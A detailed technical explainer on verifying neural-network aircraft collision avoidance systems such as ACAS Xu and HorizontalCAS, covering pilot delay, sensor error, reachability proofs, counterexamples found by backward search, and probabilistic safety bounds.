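A remote pilot's response includes delays that an onboard pilot's doesn't. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) models the pilot's decisions, delays and strength of response. The version in Stroeve's later simulations also includes the time signals take to travel between the aircraft and the control station, and can add a delay for coordination with air traffic control.

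Stroeve simulated a remote pilot following ACAS Xu's guidance for staying well clear of other traffic, which begins earlier than collision avoidance advisories. In one encounter, two drones approached at right angles, each at 110 knots. With a 12-second total delay, the responding drone turned left and right three times before it passed in front of the other, and it flew an extra 5.1 km. With a one-second delay, which represents an automatic response, it made smaller turns and flew an extra 3.7 km.

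When the paths crossed at 45 degrees, the drone kept turning back and forth and never passed. Stroeve calls this a livelock, a term from computer science for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. It resembles the VerticalCAS cycle, but the drones stayed at least 1.4 km apart, and the livelock also occurred with shorter delays. It happened partly because the simulated pilot steered back towards the planned course as soon as the guidance allowed. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) found that livelock depends on the encounter geometry and the settings of the pilot model, and they recommend testing a much wider range of pilot behaviour.

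Julian and Kochenderfer published delay tests only for VerticalCAS, although HorizontalCAS is based on the system for drones. A 12-second delay would be difficult to analyse with their method because five possible advisories over 12 seconds give up to 244 million histories for each cell. Two HorizontalCAS aircraft approaching head-on also come 4,620 ft closer in that time, so the delay would use up much of the distance in which a turn could still prevent an NMAC. An automatic response would avoid most of the delay and leave far fewer histories to check.

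## Sensor error

The proofs described so far assume that the network receives the intruder's exact position and heading. Julian and Kochenderfer tested HorizontalCAS with position errors of up to 5% of the range, and the proof failed. The errors could make the network alternate between advising strong left and strong right turns until the aircraft met. Whether this could happen in flight depends largely on how quickly real sensor errors change.

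### The true state and the measured state

An analysis with sensor error must distinguish the true state from the measured state. If *s* is the true state and *e* is the error, the network chooses an advisory for the measured state *s* + *e*, but the aircraft move from *s*.

Suppose an intruder is 10,000 ft ahead and 100 ft to the right, but the sensors place it 200 ft to the left. The network may advise a strong right turn, which would be reasonable for the measured position but turns the ownship towards the side the intruder is actually on.

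To cover every such error, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarge each cell by the maximum error and find every advisory that the network could give inside the larger box. They then move the original cell forward by one second under each of those advisories. For a cell that extends from 9,900 to 10,100 ft ahead and from 0 to 200 ft to the right, an error of 5% adds 500 ft on every side. The verifier searches for advisories from 9,400 to 10,600 ft ahead and from 500 ft left to 700 ft right, but it moves only the original 200 ft square, because the intruder is still somewhere inside it.

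Moving the enlarged cell would be a mistake, because it would treat a measurement error as a change in the intruder's actual position. The computed set would grow by another 500 ft in each direction every second, and no proof could succeed.

The box allows the full error along both axes at once, so the measured position can be up to 707 ft from the true one at a distance of 10,000 ft. However, the 5% applies to the distance to the cell's centre, so the bound is about 5 ft too small at the far corner of the example cell.

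### The test with 5% position error

The error shrinks as the aircraft approach each other, but so does the time left to turn. For a head-on encounter at the HorizontalCAS speeds:

| Range | Maximum error in each direction | Time until the aircraft meet |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 ft | 2,500 ft | 130 seconds |
| 20,000 ft | 1,000 ft | 52 seconds |
| 10,000 ft | 500 ft | 26 seconds |
| 5,000 ft | 250 ft | 13 seconds |
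| 1,000 ft | 50 ft | 2.6 seconds |

At 10,000 ft, the error equals the 500 ft horizontal limit for an NMAC. An intruder that appears exactly head-on could be on a parallel path 500 ft to either side, where it would pass the ownship at that limit.

With sensor error, the verifier ReluVal took about 100 times longer. That would raise the computing time from 227 CPU-hours to about 22,700, or more than two and a half years on a single processor. ReluVal has to split larger boxes more often, and sensor error increases the example cell's area by a factor of 36.

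Much of this work seems avoidable. The analysis without sensor error already lists the possible advisories for the ordinary cells that the enlarged cell overlaps. Merging those lists would give every advisory possible in the enlarged cell, and perhaps a few from just outside it. Cells near the edge of the grid would still need some new queries.

The proof failed because many cells had both strong left and strong right on their lists, whatever the previous advisory was. The computed set therefore includes trajectories in which the network reverses the turn every second, keeping the ownship close to its original path.

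The paper's introduction lists pilot delay and sensor error as uncertainties that the method can account for when proving safety. The test supports this for pilot delay but not for sensor error. Julian and Kochenderfer write that a heavier penalty on reversals, or an online cost that prevents multiple reversals, can fix the problem, but they report no successful proof with either. The abstract of Julian's 2020 thesis, *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, doesn't mention such a proof, although abstracts leave out many results.

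### Would fewer reversals be enough?

A heavier penalty would make the network continue a turn for longer before changing direction. Suppose that it changes from "strong left" to "strong right" only if the intruder appears more than *w* feet to the left, and changes back only if the intruder appears more than *w* feet to the right. If the intruder is directly ahead, an error of at most *e* feet can then cause repeated reversals only if *e* is greater than *w*. With a 5% error, *w* would have to be at least 500 ft at a range of 10,000 ft. The network would also respond more slowly when the intruder really does cross to the other side.

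The rule against a second reversal worked in the pilot delay test, where the network always had the correct state. With sensor error, the one permitted reversal may be a mistake. Suppose the aircraft are approaching head-on, ten seconds from meeting, and the intruder is 190 ft to the right. With a strong left turn, they would pass about 780 ft apart. But at that range the error can be up to 193 ft, enough to make the intruder appear to be on the left, and the network may advise a strong right turn. The ownship would then cross the intruder's path and pass only about 400 ft away, which is an NMAC if the aircraft are at the same altitude. If the change to "strong right" used up the permitted reversal, the rule would stop the system from reversing again to correct the mistake.

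A mistake like this is much less dangerous when the aircraft are farther apart. If they are 10,000 ft apart, the ownship can turn in either direction and move more than 2,000 ft sideways before they meet. The rule might work if the system settled on a direction early, but confirming this would require a new reachability analysis.

Simulations of the standardised ACAS Xa also show that preventing a reversal can be dangerous. In an example from Stroeve, two aircraft are descending and only the first pilot follows advisories. Without sensor error, the system advises that pilot to maintain the descent, then reverses to a climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically. With sensor error, it can advise the pilot to descend faster instead, and the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

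### Errors that jump from side to side

The HorizontalCAS analysis limits the size of the error but not how fast it changes, so the intruder can appear 500 ft to the left one second and 500 ft to the right the next. This apparent speed of 1,000 ft/s is more than five times the intruder's actual speed.

Real errors usually persist for longer. Katz and colleagues note that errors in transponder-based bearing measurements are correlated in time, and that collision avoidance systems use methods such as Kalman filtering, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. In Stroeve's model, some errors are constant throughout an encounter. Others vary around zero, and each value depends partly on the one before:

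e(t + 1) = ρ · e(t) + a new random error

The closer ρ is to 1, the more slowly the error changes.

The analysis remains valid when the error can jump, because the computed set still includes every slowly changing error. A successful proof would therefore have covered both kinds of error. The failure is less informative, because the path to an NMAC may require a sequence of errors that no real sensor produces. For example, a constant error that placed the intruder 5% of the range too far to the right would not by itself make the network keep changing direction.

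A less pessimistic analysis could treat constant errors separately. It could divide the range from −5% to +5% into ten parts for each of the two directions and run the reachability calculation once for each of the 100 combinations. Each run would then need to allow for an uncertainty of half a percent either side of a known shift. Slowly varying errors would be harder to handle, because the analysis would have to store the current error with each cell.

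Another approach is to look for a sequence of errors that actually causes a collision. Julian's thesis presents a method to search for the most likely sequence of small input disturbances that makes a network-controlled system fail. If the most likely sequence for HorizontalCAS required the intruder to jump from side to side, the failed proof would be less worrying.

A system can be sensitive to small errors and still be safe. Irfan and colleagues found that a slight change in input can sometimes change the advisory from their networks for small drones, but their closed-loop analysis showed that the system would not reach a collision.

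### How accurate the sensors are

Aircraft with ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) transmit their own position, usually obtained from satellite navigation. US rules require this position to be accurate to within 0.05 nautical miles (about 304 ft) with 95% probability. This limit is the same at any range, so it is stricter than the 5% bound when the aircraft are more than one nautical mile apart and looser when they are closer. At 2,000 ft, for example, the 5% bound allows an error of only 100 ft. Satellite navigation is normally much more accurate than the rules require, but a proof has to use a limit that the equipment always meets, and the rules allow errors larger than 304 ft 5% of the time. A collision avoidance system also has to check ADS-B positions by transponder interrogation before using them.

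In transponder interrogation, the ownship sends a radio signal and the intruder's transponder replies. The system calculates the range from the delay, and a timing error of about one microsecond changes the result by 500 ft. Bearing is much harder to measure because the system estimates it from differences in the signal's strength and phase at the antenna. A sideways error of 5% of the range corresponds to less than 3° of bearing, and errors of several degrees are common with TCAS antennas. At 10,000 ft, a 6° error puts the intruder about 1,050 ft to the side of its true position, more than twice what the HorizontalCAS test allowed. Poor bearing measurements were a main reason engineers abandoned TCAS III, an earlier plan to add turn advisories to TCAS.

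Air-to-air radar doesn't need a transponder on the intruder. It usually measures horizontal position well but altitude less accurately. At a range of 10,000 ft, an error of 1° in the vertical angle changes the estimated altitude by about 175 ft.

Stroeve gives a standard deviation of 76 ft for the combined altimeter errors of two aircraft, in simulations at about 12,000 ft. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measured altitude difference is wrong by more than 100 ft, the vertical NMAC limit, in about 19% of encounters. Julian and Kochenderfer published no sensor-error test for VerticalCAS, but this figure suggests that such a test would be hard to pass. If the error were bounded at three standard deviations, or 228 ft, an intruder 200 ft above the ownship could appear to be 28 ft below it. Many cells near the intruder's altitude would then probably have both "climb" and "descend"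 on their lists.

The consequences are often less serious than that suggests. In another of Stroeve's simulations, TCAS told the higher of two aircraft to descend and the lower one to climb, probably because altimeter errors reversed their apparent positions. The aircraft still passed with 516 ft of vertical separation, compared with 684 ft without sensor error. In most of the simulations, sensor errors added less to the probability of an NMAC than either pilot behaviour or encounter geometry. They mattered more when an aircraft changed its vertical rate, and in those encounters they added more risk for ACAS Xa than for TCAS.

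Stroeve also criticises the usual way of allowing for altimeter error, which is to simulate an encounter without it and then add a random error to the final separation. This method ignores any effect of the error on the advisories. When he included the errors during the simulation, the estimated NMAC probability for ACAS Xa was 63% higher in encounters with turns, 20% higher in those with changes of vertical rate and 10% higher in those with both. The increases for TCAS were between 5.6% and 8%. Neither estimate changed for straight flight, where the risk was almost zero. Stroeve suggests that designers may have made ACAS Xa less robust by tuning it with the simpler method. A reachability analysis avoids this problem because the error affects the choice of advisory at every step.

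According to the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, ACAS Xa is between 16% and 24% safer than TCAS when pilots follow their advisories, depending on whether intruders broadcast ADS-B.

### What the 5% bound leaves out

The HorizontalCAS test enlarged the cells only in position, so it assumed the intruder's relative heading was exact. If the system estimates heading from successive positions, position errors cause heading errors. At 185 ft/s, an intruder covers 1,850 ft in ten seconds. If its measured position is 50 ft too far left at the start and 50 ft too far right at the end, the estimated heading is wrong by about 3°, and each cell spans only 1° of heading.

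The test also assumes that τ is exact. Suppose the intruder is 1,000 ft above and closing vertically at 1,000 ft/min, so it will be within 100 ft of the ownship's altitude in 54 seconds. If the system measures the closing rate as 800 ft/min, it calculates 67.5 seconds. After rounding down, it uses the network for τ = 60 instead of the one for τ = 40. An analysis could cover such errors without new verifier queries by merging the lists from both networks. Speed errors are different because speed isn't an input to these networks. An intruder faster than 185 ft/s would move further each second than the analysis allows.

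A larger error bound can't account for an intruder that the system doesn't detect. Small aircraft such as gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, so detecting them requires radar or cameras. According to the avionics manufacturer Sagetech, uncrewed aircraft with ACAS Xr, another variant of ACAS X, must be able to receive data from at least one sensor that doesn't depend on the intruder's equipment. The late-start result for HorizontalCAS suggests that such a sensor would have to detect an intruder directly ahead from more than 11,600 ft away, although that proof assumes exact measurements.

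A false track may make the system turn to avoid an aircraft that isn't there. The turn is only a nuisance when no other traffic is nearby, but if there is also a real intruder, a safety proof that assumes a single intruder no longer applies.

### How ACAS X handles an uncertain state

TCAS uses a single estimate of the encounter and withholds an advisory if the intruder's track is too uncertain. ACAS X instead averages the table's scores over its weighted possible states. For advisory *a*, with *w*(*s*) as the weight of state *s*:

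score of a = Σ w(s) · Q(s, a)

The result can differ from the best advisory for the most likely state. Suppose the intruder is probably slightly above the ownship but may be slightly below, and the table contains these invented scores:

| | Weight | Climb | Descend | COC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder above | 0.6 | −100 | −10 | −30 |
| Intruder below | 0.4 | −10 | −100 | −30 |
| Weighted average | | −64 | −46 | −30 |

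A system that uses only the most likely state would advise a descent. ACAS X would choose COC and wait for better information, because the wrong manoeuvre is much worse than a short delay. However, the table's scores are calculated as if the system will know the exact state from the next second onwards, so their average can underestimate the risk of waiting if the uncertainty persists.

HorizontalCAS could average its scores in the same way. But Julian and Kochenderfer tested each network on a single estimate, so their failed proof doesn't show how the system would perform with averaging. It might alternate between turn directions less often, because a measurement that only slightly favours one direction would no longer determine the turn by itself.

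A proof that assumes a single state estimate wouldn't necessarily apply to a system that averages over several. In the example, COC is the best advisory on average, although it isn't the best in either state. The verifier lists only advisories that are best at some point in the enlarged cell, so it could miss one that is best only on average.

Comparing advisories in pairs would solve this problem, provided that all the possible states lie within the enlarged cell. An advisory can have the best average score only if it scores at least as well as each alternative somewhere in the cell, though not necessarily at the same point for every alternative. In the example, COC stays on the list because it scores better than "climb" when the intruder is above and better than "descend" when it is below. HorizontalCAS has five advisories, so this check would take up to 20 pairwise comparisons per cell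 instead of five queries.

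## Failed proofs and real collisions

A failed reachability proof may be a false alarm caused by over-approximation. A counterexample is much stronger evidence because it gives an exact starting state, from which anyone who has the network can simulate the encounter and see whether it ends in an NMAC. In 2022, Bak and Tran found such counterexamples for the ACAS Xu prototype networks, which other researchers had already proved safe for limited sets of starting states.

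### A failure that smaller cells removed

Irfan and colleagues applied Julian and Kochenderfer's method to 50 networks they had trained on an early table for ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. The ownship flew at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s, with δ = 0. The proof failed with 6.9 million cells but succeeded with 34.6 million, showing that the aircraft stayed at least 1,000 ft apart. The networks and the limits on motion were the same both times, so the first failure was a false alarm.

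They then raised δ and ran the same analysis on the table itself, taking the advisory from the nearest table entry. They also repeated both analyses for intruders that start at the ownship's altitude and at the edge of the grid. The figures are the minimum horizontal separation, and a proof needs at least 500 ft:

| δ (°/s) | Network, any starting altitude | Table, any starting altitude | Network, same altitude | Table, same altitude |
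|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,601 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1 | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2 | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |
| 0.3 | not given | not given | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.4 | not given | not given | 922 ft | 485 ft |
| 0.5 | not given | not given | 820 ft | 460 ft |

At δ = 0.2, the proof for any starting altitude fails by 25 ft. Irfan and colleagues note that over-approximation could be the cause, but they report no run with even smaller cells, so the failure remains unexplained.

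The table did worse than the networks in all but one of the comparisons. Compression therefore needn't make a system less safe, although part of the difference may come from the analysis. The table's advisory regions have jagged edges because each lookup takes the nearest entry, and this could put two advisories in more of the cells. A check of single evaluations would have made the networks look worse. Irfan and colleagues tested 45 networks this way, and for one of them they could confirm the expected advisory in only 67% of the sampled volume.

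### Proofs for parts of the ACAS Xu prototype

The 45 prototype networks are harder to analyse than those of HorizontalCAS. Each has six hidden layers of 50 units and takes both aircraft's speeds as inputs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude. It fixes the ownship's speed at 700 ft/s and the intruder's at 600 ft/s, and assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the sensors first detect it at 8,000 ft.

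They divided the possible starting positions into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, which makes 198,764 boxes. For each box they computed a forward reachable set that bounded the motion throughout each second, not only at its end. When a box failed, they split it into eight and tried again, up to twice. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe until the intruder left the 8,000 ft circle. The proved share was around 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere.

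The other 9.7% of states are unproven, and a few of them must be unsafe. In this model an advisory takes effect one second after the network receives the state, so the ownship always flies straight for the first second. If the intruder starts exactly ahead and flies straight at the ownship, the aircraft close at 1,300 ft/s and pass only about 485 ft apart, even if the ownship begins a strong turn after that second. This happens only when the two are aimed almost exactly at each other. Over-approximation probably explains many of the other failures, because the method merges boxes whenever an encounter has produced more than five, and each merged box contains extra states.

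Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor on the aircraft could use the map of unproven states to switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in one of those states.

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, examines the same five networks in ten scenarios, such as a head-on approach and a fast intruder coming from behind. Each scenario fixes the speeds and headings of both aircraft and lets the ownship start anywhere in a rectangle of 10,000 by 400 ft. The verification tools NNV and nnenum both proved all ten scenarios safe. NNV took an average of 39 hours per scenario and nnenum less than three minutes.

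Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 75% that Clavière and colleagues achieved for intruders from the side. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the intruder starts at least 43,736 ft away in these scenarios, which gives the ownship far more time to turn. The networks also give a new advisory every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they didn't intend the ten scenarios to cover the whole state space.

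The two tools also produced different advisories at one step in two scenarios. In the scenario with the fast intruder behind, the simulated ownship positions then differed by up to about 1,100 ft. Small differences in how the tools calculate the motion may explain this. Both versions were safe, but the difference shows why it matters to replay a counterexample on the actual network.

*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, a later study by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, combined nnenum with Verse, a tool that computes how a system of several aircraft can move. In one scenario, none of the ownship's possible paths crossed the intruder's path. In the other, about half did. The aircraft may reach a crossing point at different times, so the second result is neither a proof of safety nor a counterexample.

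### Working backwards from every NMAC

Bak and Tran avoided over-approximation by changing the system they analysed. They round the relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before the network runs, which they call state quantisation, but they don't round the aircraft's motion. The rounding gives every state in a grid box the same advisory, which the analysis can find by running the network once.

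The search runs backwards in time:

1. Place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. List every NMAC, with all the possible ownship positions, headings, speeds and last advisories, and divide the list into pieces along the grid lines.
2. For each piece, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Find the grid boxes that this earlier region touches. Run the network for each box and each possible previous advisory, and keep the box only if the network gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
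4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains. Stop when nothing remains or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is beyond the system's range.
5. If a path leads back that far, take a starting state from it and run the original system without rounding. If this also ends in an NMAC, it is a real counterexample. If it doesn't, halve the grid spacing in one dimension and start again.

In step 3, suppose the earlier region touches nine boxes and the last advisory was "strong right". If the network gives "strong right" in only eight of them, the encounter can't have come through the ninth, so the search drops it.

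Step 2 is exact because each advisory gives one known turn rate. Let *c* be the angle in radians that the ownship turns in one second, positive to the left. If the ownship ends the second at (*x*, *y*) with velocity (*v*ₓ, *v*ᵧ), it began at:

x₀ = x − v_x · (sin c)/c − v_y · (1 − cos c)/c

y₀ = y − v_y · (sin c)/c + v_x · (1 − cos c)/c

Once the advisory is known, everything that multiplies a velocity here is a constant. A region with flat sides therefore comes from an earlier region with flat sides, and the calculation doesn't have to enlarge that earlier region to fit a box. However, the method can't easily allow for imprecise turns, because with δ above zero, *c* would vary and the step would no longer be exact.

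Bak and Tran prove that if the search finds no path from any piece back to a starting state, the rounded system is safe (soundness). They also prove that repeated refinement must end with either a safe rounded system or a collision in the original one (completeness).

These two outcomes don't exclude each other. The rounded system may be safe when the original isn't, because their advisories can differ within a box. The completeness theorem doesn't guarantee a quick answer. If a region of starting states leads to collisions by the same sequence of advisories, the analysis will find it with a fine enough grid. If only isolated states do, the argument relies on the limited precision of computer numbers, and the grid might have to be as fine as that precision. In theory, a backward path could also continue forever without reaching a starting state, although Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

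### Collisions under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran assume conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys each advisory instantly and turns at exactly 1.5° or 3° per second, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, the ranges for which the designers trained the networks.

The first grid was coarse, with steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, and divided the NMACs into 1,267,200 pieces. The search usually took less than a minute to find a starting state from which the original networks, without rounding, also allowed an NMAC.

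In one example, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, yet 56 seconds later the aircraft are only 309 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. But the existing range and advisories seem to be enough. If the ownship had held a strong right turn from the same moment, it would have flown in a circle that stayed about 2,500 ft from the intruder's track, preventing the NMAC.

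### The tail chase

Bak and Tran call another case "particularly concerning" because the system itself causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s, is already to one side of the intruder's track and is moving away from it. From the published starting state, the aircraft would pass about 4,260 ft apart if neither turned. The trace shows what happens instead, and the distance from the track follows from its figures:

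| Seconds from the start | Distance between aircraft | Ownship's distance from the intruder's track | Ownship's direction relative to the track | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 ft | 2,190 ft | 17° away from it | COC |
| 7 | 54,540 ft | 2,420 ft | 17° away from it | weak right |
| 18 | 43,699 ft | 2,610 ft | almost parallel | weak right |
| 38 | 23,890 ft | 2,050 ft | 29° towards it | weak right |
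| 54 | 7,604 ft | 840 ft | 53° towards it | strong right |
| 61 | 254 ft | 130 ft | 71° towards it | NMAC |

The first 11 seconds of the turn are harmless. If the network had then returned to COC, the ownship would have flown parallel to the track and the intruder would have passed about 2,600 ft to the side. The danger comes only from continuing the turn, so an open-loop check could miss it.

Designers usually judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces NMACs overall. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well by that measure and still cause some collisions that wouldn't have happened without it.

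### A bearing that jumps from −180° to 180°

The networks take the intruder's bearing as an angle between −π and π (−180° and 180°), measured from the ownship's nose. The two ends of this range meet directly behind the ownship. If an intruder there drifts slightly from one side to the other, its bearing changes by a degree or so, but the network's input jumps by almost 360°.

In the published example, the ownship flies at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 390 ft/s. They begin on a collision course at the same altitude. After 55 seconds the network advises a weak left turn, which the ownship holds for almost a minute and a half. By then it is flying nearly parallel to the intruder, about 200 ft from its track, and the intruder is almost directly behind:

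| Seconds from the start | Distance | Intruder's bearing | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5,131 ft | −179.29° | weak left |
| 141 | 4,852 ft | 179.39° | strong right |
| 142 | 4,573 ft | −177.43° | strong right |
| 157 | 471 ft | 162.06° | NMAC |

The reversal caused the NMAC. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the intruder would have passed almost 700 ft away. Instead, the ownship turned right for 16 seconds, back across the intruder's track.

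Bak and Tran consider the jump in bearing a strong candidate for the root cause, and the timing supports this. The bearing jumps back one second later without restoring the left turn, but by then the previous advisory is "strong right", so a different network is in use. That network was trained on a table that penalises reversals, so it is likely to continue the right turn even if a reversal would be better.

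The jump doesn't seem sufficient by itself, though, because the bearing also jumps 17 seconds into the tail chase and the advisory stays the same. The networks may be vulnerable only when the scores for left and right are already close. A direct test would be to train networks on the same table with the intruder's position as *x* and *y*, which don't jump, and replay the encounter. HorizontalCAS and the small-drone networks already use such inputs for their safety analyses. Their relative-heading input still jumps when the two aircraft fly in opposite directions, but replacing that angle with its sine and cosine would remove this jump too.

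This case is also the most realistic of the published examples. A slow drone and a turboprop airliner might well fly at its speeds of about 66 and 231 knots. In the tail chase, by contrast, the intruder flies at about 650 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise.

### Speeds at which a proof succeeds

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They then proved the rounded system safe against an intruder at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s. The proof used a grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, covered 3.7 million pieces, and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

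The result has little practical value for drones, because 1,000 ft/s is almost 600 knots. The system is unsafe just below that speed. With the ownship at 964.1 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s, the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation, 75 seconds after the start. This NMAC is only 1.5 ft inside the limit, and the aircraft are already moving apart. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude throughout, the rounded system was safe for ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s.

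Bak and Tran also ran their method at the speeds in the HorizontalCAS proofs, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. They proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds, compared with 227 CPU-hours for HorizontalCAS. Since all 128 processors can share the work, it is fairer to count their run as about two CPU-hours, which is still about a hundredth of the HorizontalCAS time. The longer calculation, however, covers networks without rounding, and its lists of advisories can be reused for other limits on turn rate.

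More importantly, a proof at one pair of speeds is weak evidence about any other pair. The prototype networks pass with rounding at 200 and 185 ft/s but allow a collision at 111 and 390 ft/s. The HorizontalCAS and small-drone proofs each cover only one pair.

Checking only at whole seconds matters more at these speeds than for HorizontalCAS, because two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s could cross the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC region between checks. The proofs could therefore miss an NMAC, though the counterexamples are still valid. Covering every starting position reduces this gap. For any encounter that crosses the region between checks, there is another that starts a fraction of a second further along and would be inside the region at a whole second. The proof rules out that second encounter, but it can still miss the first if the shift in timing changes the advisories enough to alter the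 outcome.

### What random simulation misses

The designers of the prototype networks had simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and about one in 10,000 ended in an NMAC. Those results couldn't show whether the noise or the networks were responsible. Bak and Tran therefore ran their own simulations under the ideal assumptions, choosing starting states uniformly at random. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million for level encounters and another 100 for encounters in which vertical separation is running out:

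| | Level encounters | Vertical separation running out |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated NMAC | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In the second kind of encounter, most batches contained no NMACs. A team that ran only one batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe. An NMAC in this kind of encounter requires the aircraft to be close at the exact moment τ reaches zero, so a random starting state must lead to the right timing as well as the right geometry.

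The simulations were also misleading about which encounters are dangerous. In every level NMAC they produced, the intruder flew at 928 ft/s or more, averaging 998 ft/s, while the ownship averaged 133 ft/s. (The paper's text describes the intruder as slow and the ownship as fast, but its figures show the reverse.) The encounter with the jumping bearing has an intruder at 390 ft/s, and none of the 150 million simulations produced anything like it. From the simulations alone, an engineer could have wrongly inferred that only extremely fast intruders cause trouble.

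Bak and Tran compared their method with simple simulation from random starting states. Only about one in 400 of those states would bring the aircraft within 500 ft of each other if neither turned, so most runs tested very little. Methods that steer a simulation towards failure, such as the search in Julian's thesis, would probably find more collisions. But no amount of simulation could have proved the system safe at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s.

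By the same estimate, nearly 4,000 of the 1.5 million level encounters would have led to an NMAC without any avoidance, or somewhat fewer if checked only at whole seconds. The networks therefore prevented more than 99% of them, but the 17 that still occurred mean that the system cannot be proved safe.

### Repairing the networks

One way to repair a network is to find inputs where it violates a property, add them to its training data and repeat until the verifier finds no more. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this to the 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, one of the ten open-loop properties. Repairing a network to satisfy such a property doesn't remove the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Training on the collisions themselves would be harder, because someone would have to decide which of the 54 turn advisories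 in the tail chase were wrong, and correcting them could cause a collision elsewhere.

Other researchers try to make the compressed system agree with the table. Christensen and colleagues propose "safety nets", which store the table's entries for regions where the network is unreliable and use them instead of the network's output. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the networks it examines matched the table's advisory in only about 57% to 70% of the states that require a manoeuvre. It proposes replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, which store a function as a compact graph of yes-or-no questions.

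Both proposals would remove Bak and Tran's collisions only if the table doesn't cause them too. Bak and Tran didn't test the table, and in the small-drone analysis it usually left less distance between the aircraft than the networks did. The tail chase could come from a compression error, or the networks could be reproducing the behaviour of a table optimised to allow for aircraft that turn at random. Replaying the published starting states on the original table would distinguish between the two, but outside researchers may not be able to do this because the 2023 repair paper describes the networks' training data as unavailable.

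## Guarantees in probability and guarantees without a time limit

In Bak and Tran's simulations, the prototype networks prevented more than 99% of NMACs, but a reachability analysis can only show that an NMAC is possible. Researchers have sought more informative guarantees in two ways. One is to compute an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC. The other is to check that the network always chooses a manoeuvre already proven safe, which gives a guarantee with no time limit.

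### An upper bound on the probability

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* computes such a bound for VerticalCAS. The calculation is standard for a system with finitely many states. An NMAC state has probability 1. For any other state *s*, the probability is the average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) · P(s′)

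Here π(s) is the advisory that the system gives in state *s*. This equation has the same structure as the Bellman equation used to compute the table, so the same method can solve it.

A neural network accepts infinitely many states, so the method divides them into cells and uses ReluVal to list the advisories possible in each. It then makes two pessimistic assumptions. It takes the worst advisory on the list. It also gives the full probability of each outcome, such as a normal response by the pilot, to the worst cell that the outcome could lead to:

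P(c) = max over advisories a of Σ pᵢ · (highest P(c′) among the cells that outcome i touches)

For example, suppose that the network could advise either "climb" or "descend" somewhere in a cell. The pilot responds normally with probability 0.5, sharply with probability 0.3 and in the wrong direction with probability 0.2. Each outcome touches two cells, whose NMAC probabilities are invented here:

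| Outcome | Probability | Cells touched after "climb" | Cells touched after "descend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal response | 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Sharp response | 0.3 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Wrong direction | 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.18 and 0.20 |

The calculation gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.073 for "climb" and 0.058 for "descend", so the bound for the cell is 0.073. Parts of the cell may be much safer. For instance, in a part where a response in the wrong direction leads only to the 0.10 cell, the figure for "climb" would be 0.033.

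The bound therefore uses probabilities for the aircraft's behavior but the worst case for the network's advisories. If the network gives a bad advisory in 1% of a cell, the bound is calculated as if the network gave that advisory everywhere in the cell.

### Splitting cells only where it helps

Julian and Kochenderfer's reachability analysis uses a grid fixed in advance, while the probabilistic method starts with one cell covering the whole input space. If the verifier finds more than one possible advisory in a cell, the method splits the cell and checks the pieces, repeating this until each piece has a single advisory or has reached a minimum size. The final cells are large inside each advisory's region and small along the borders.

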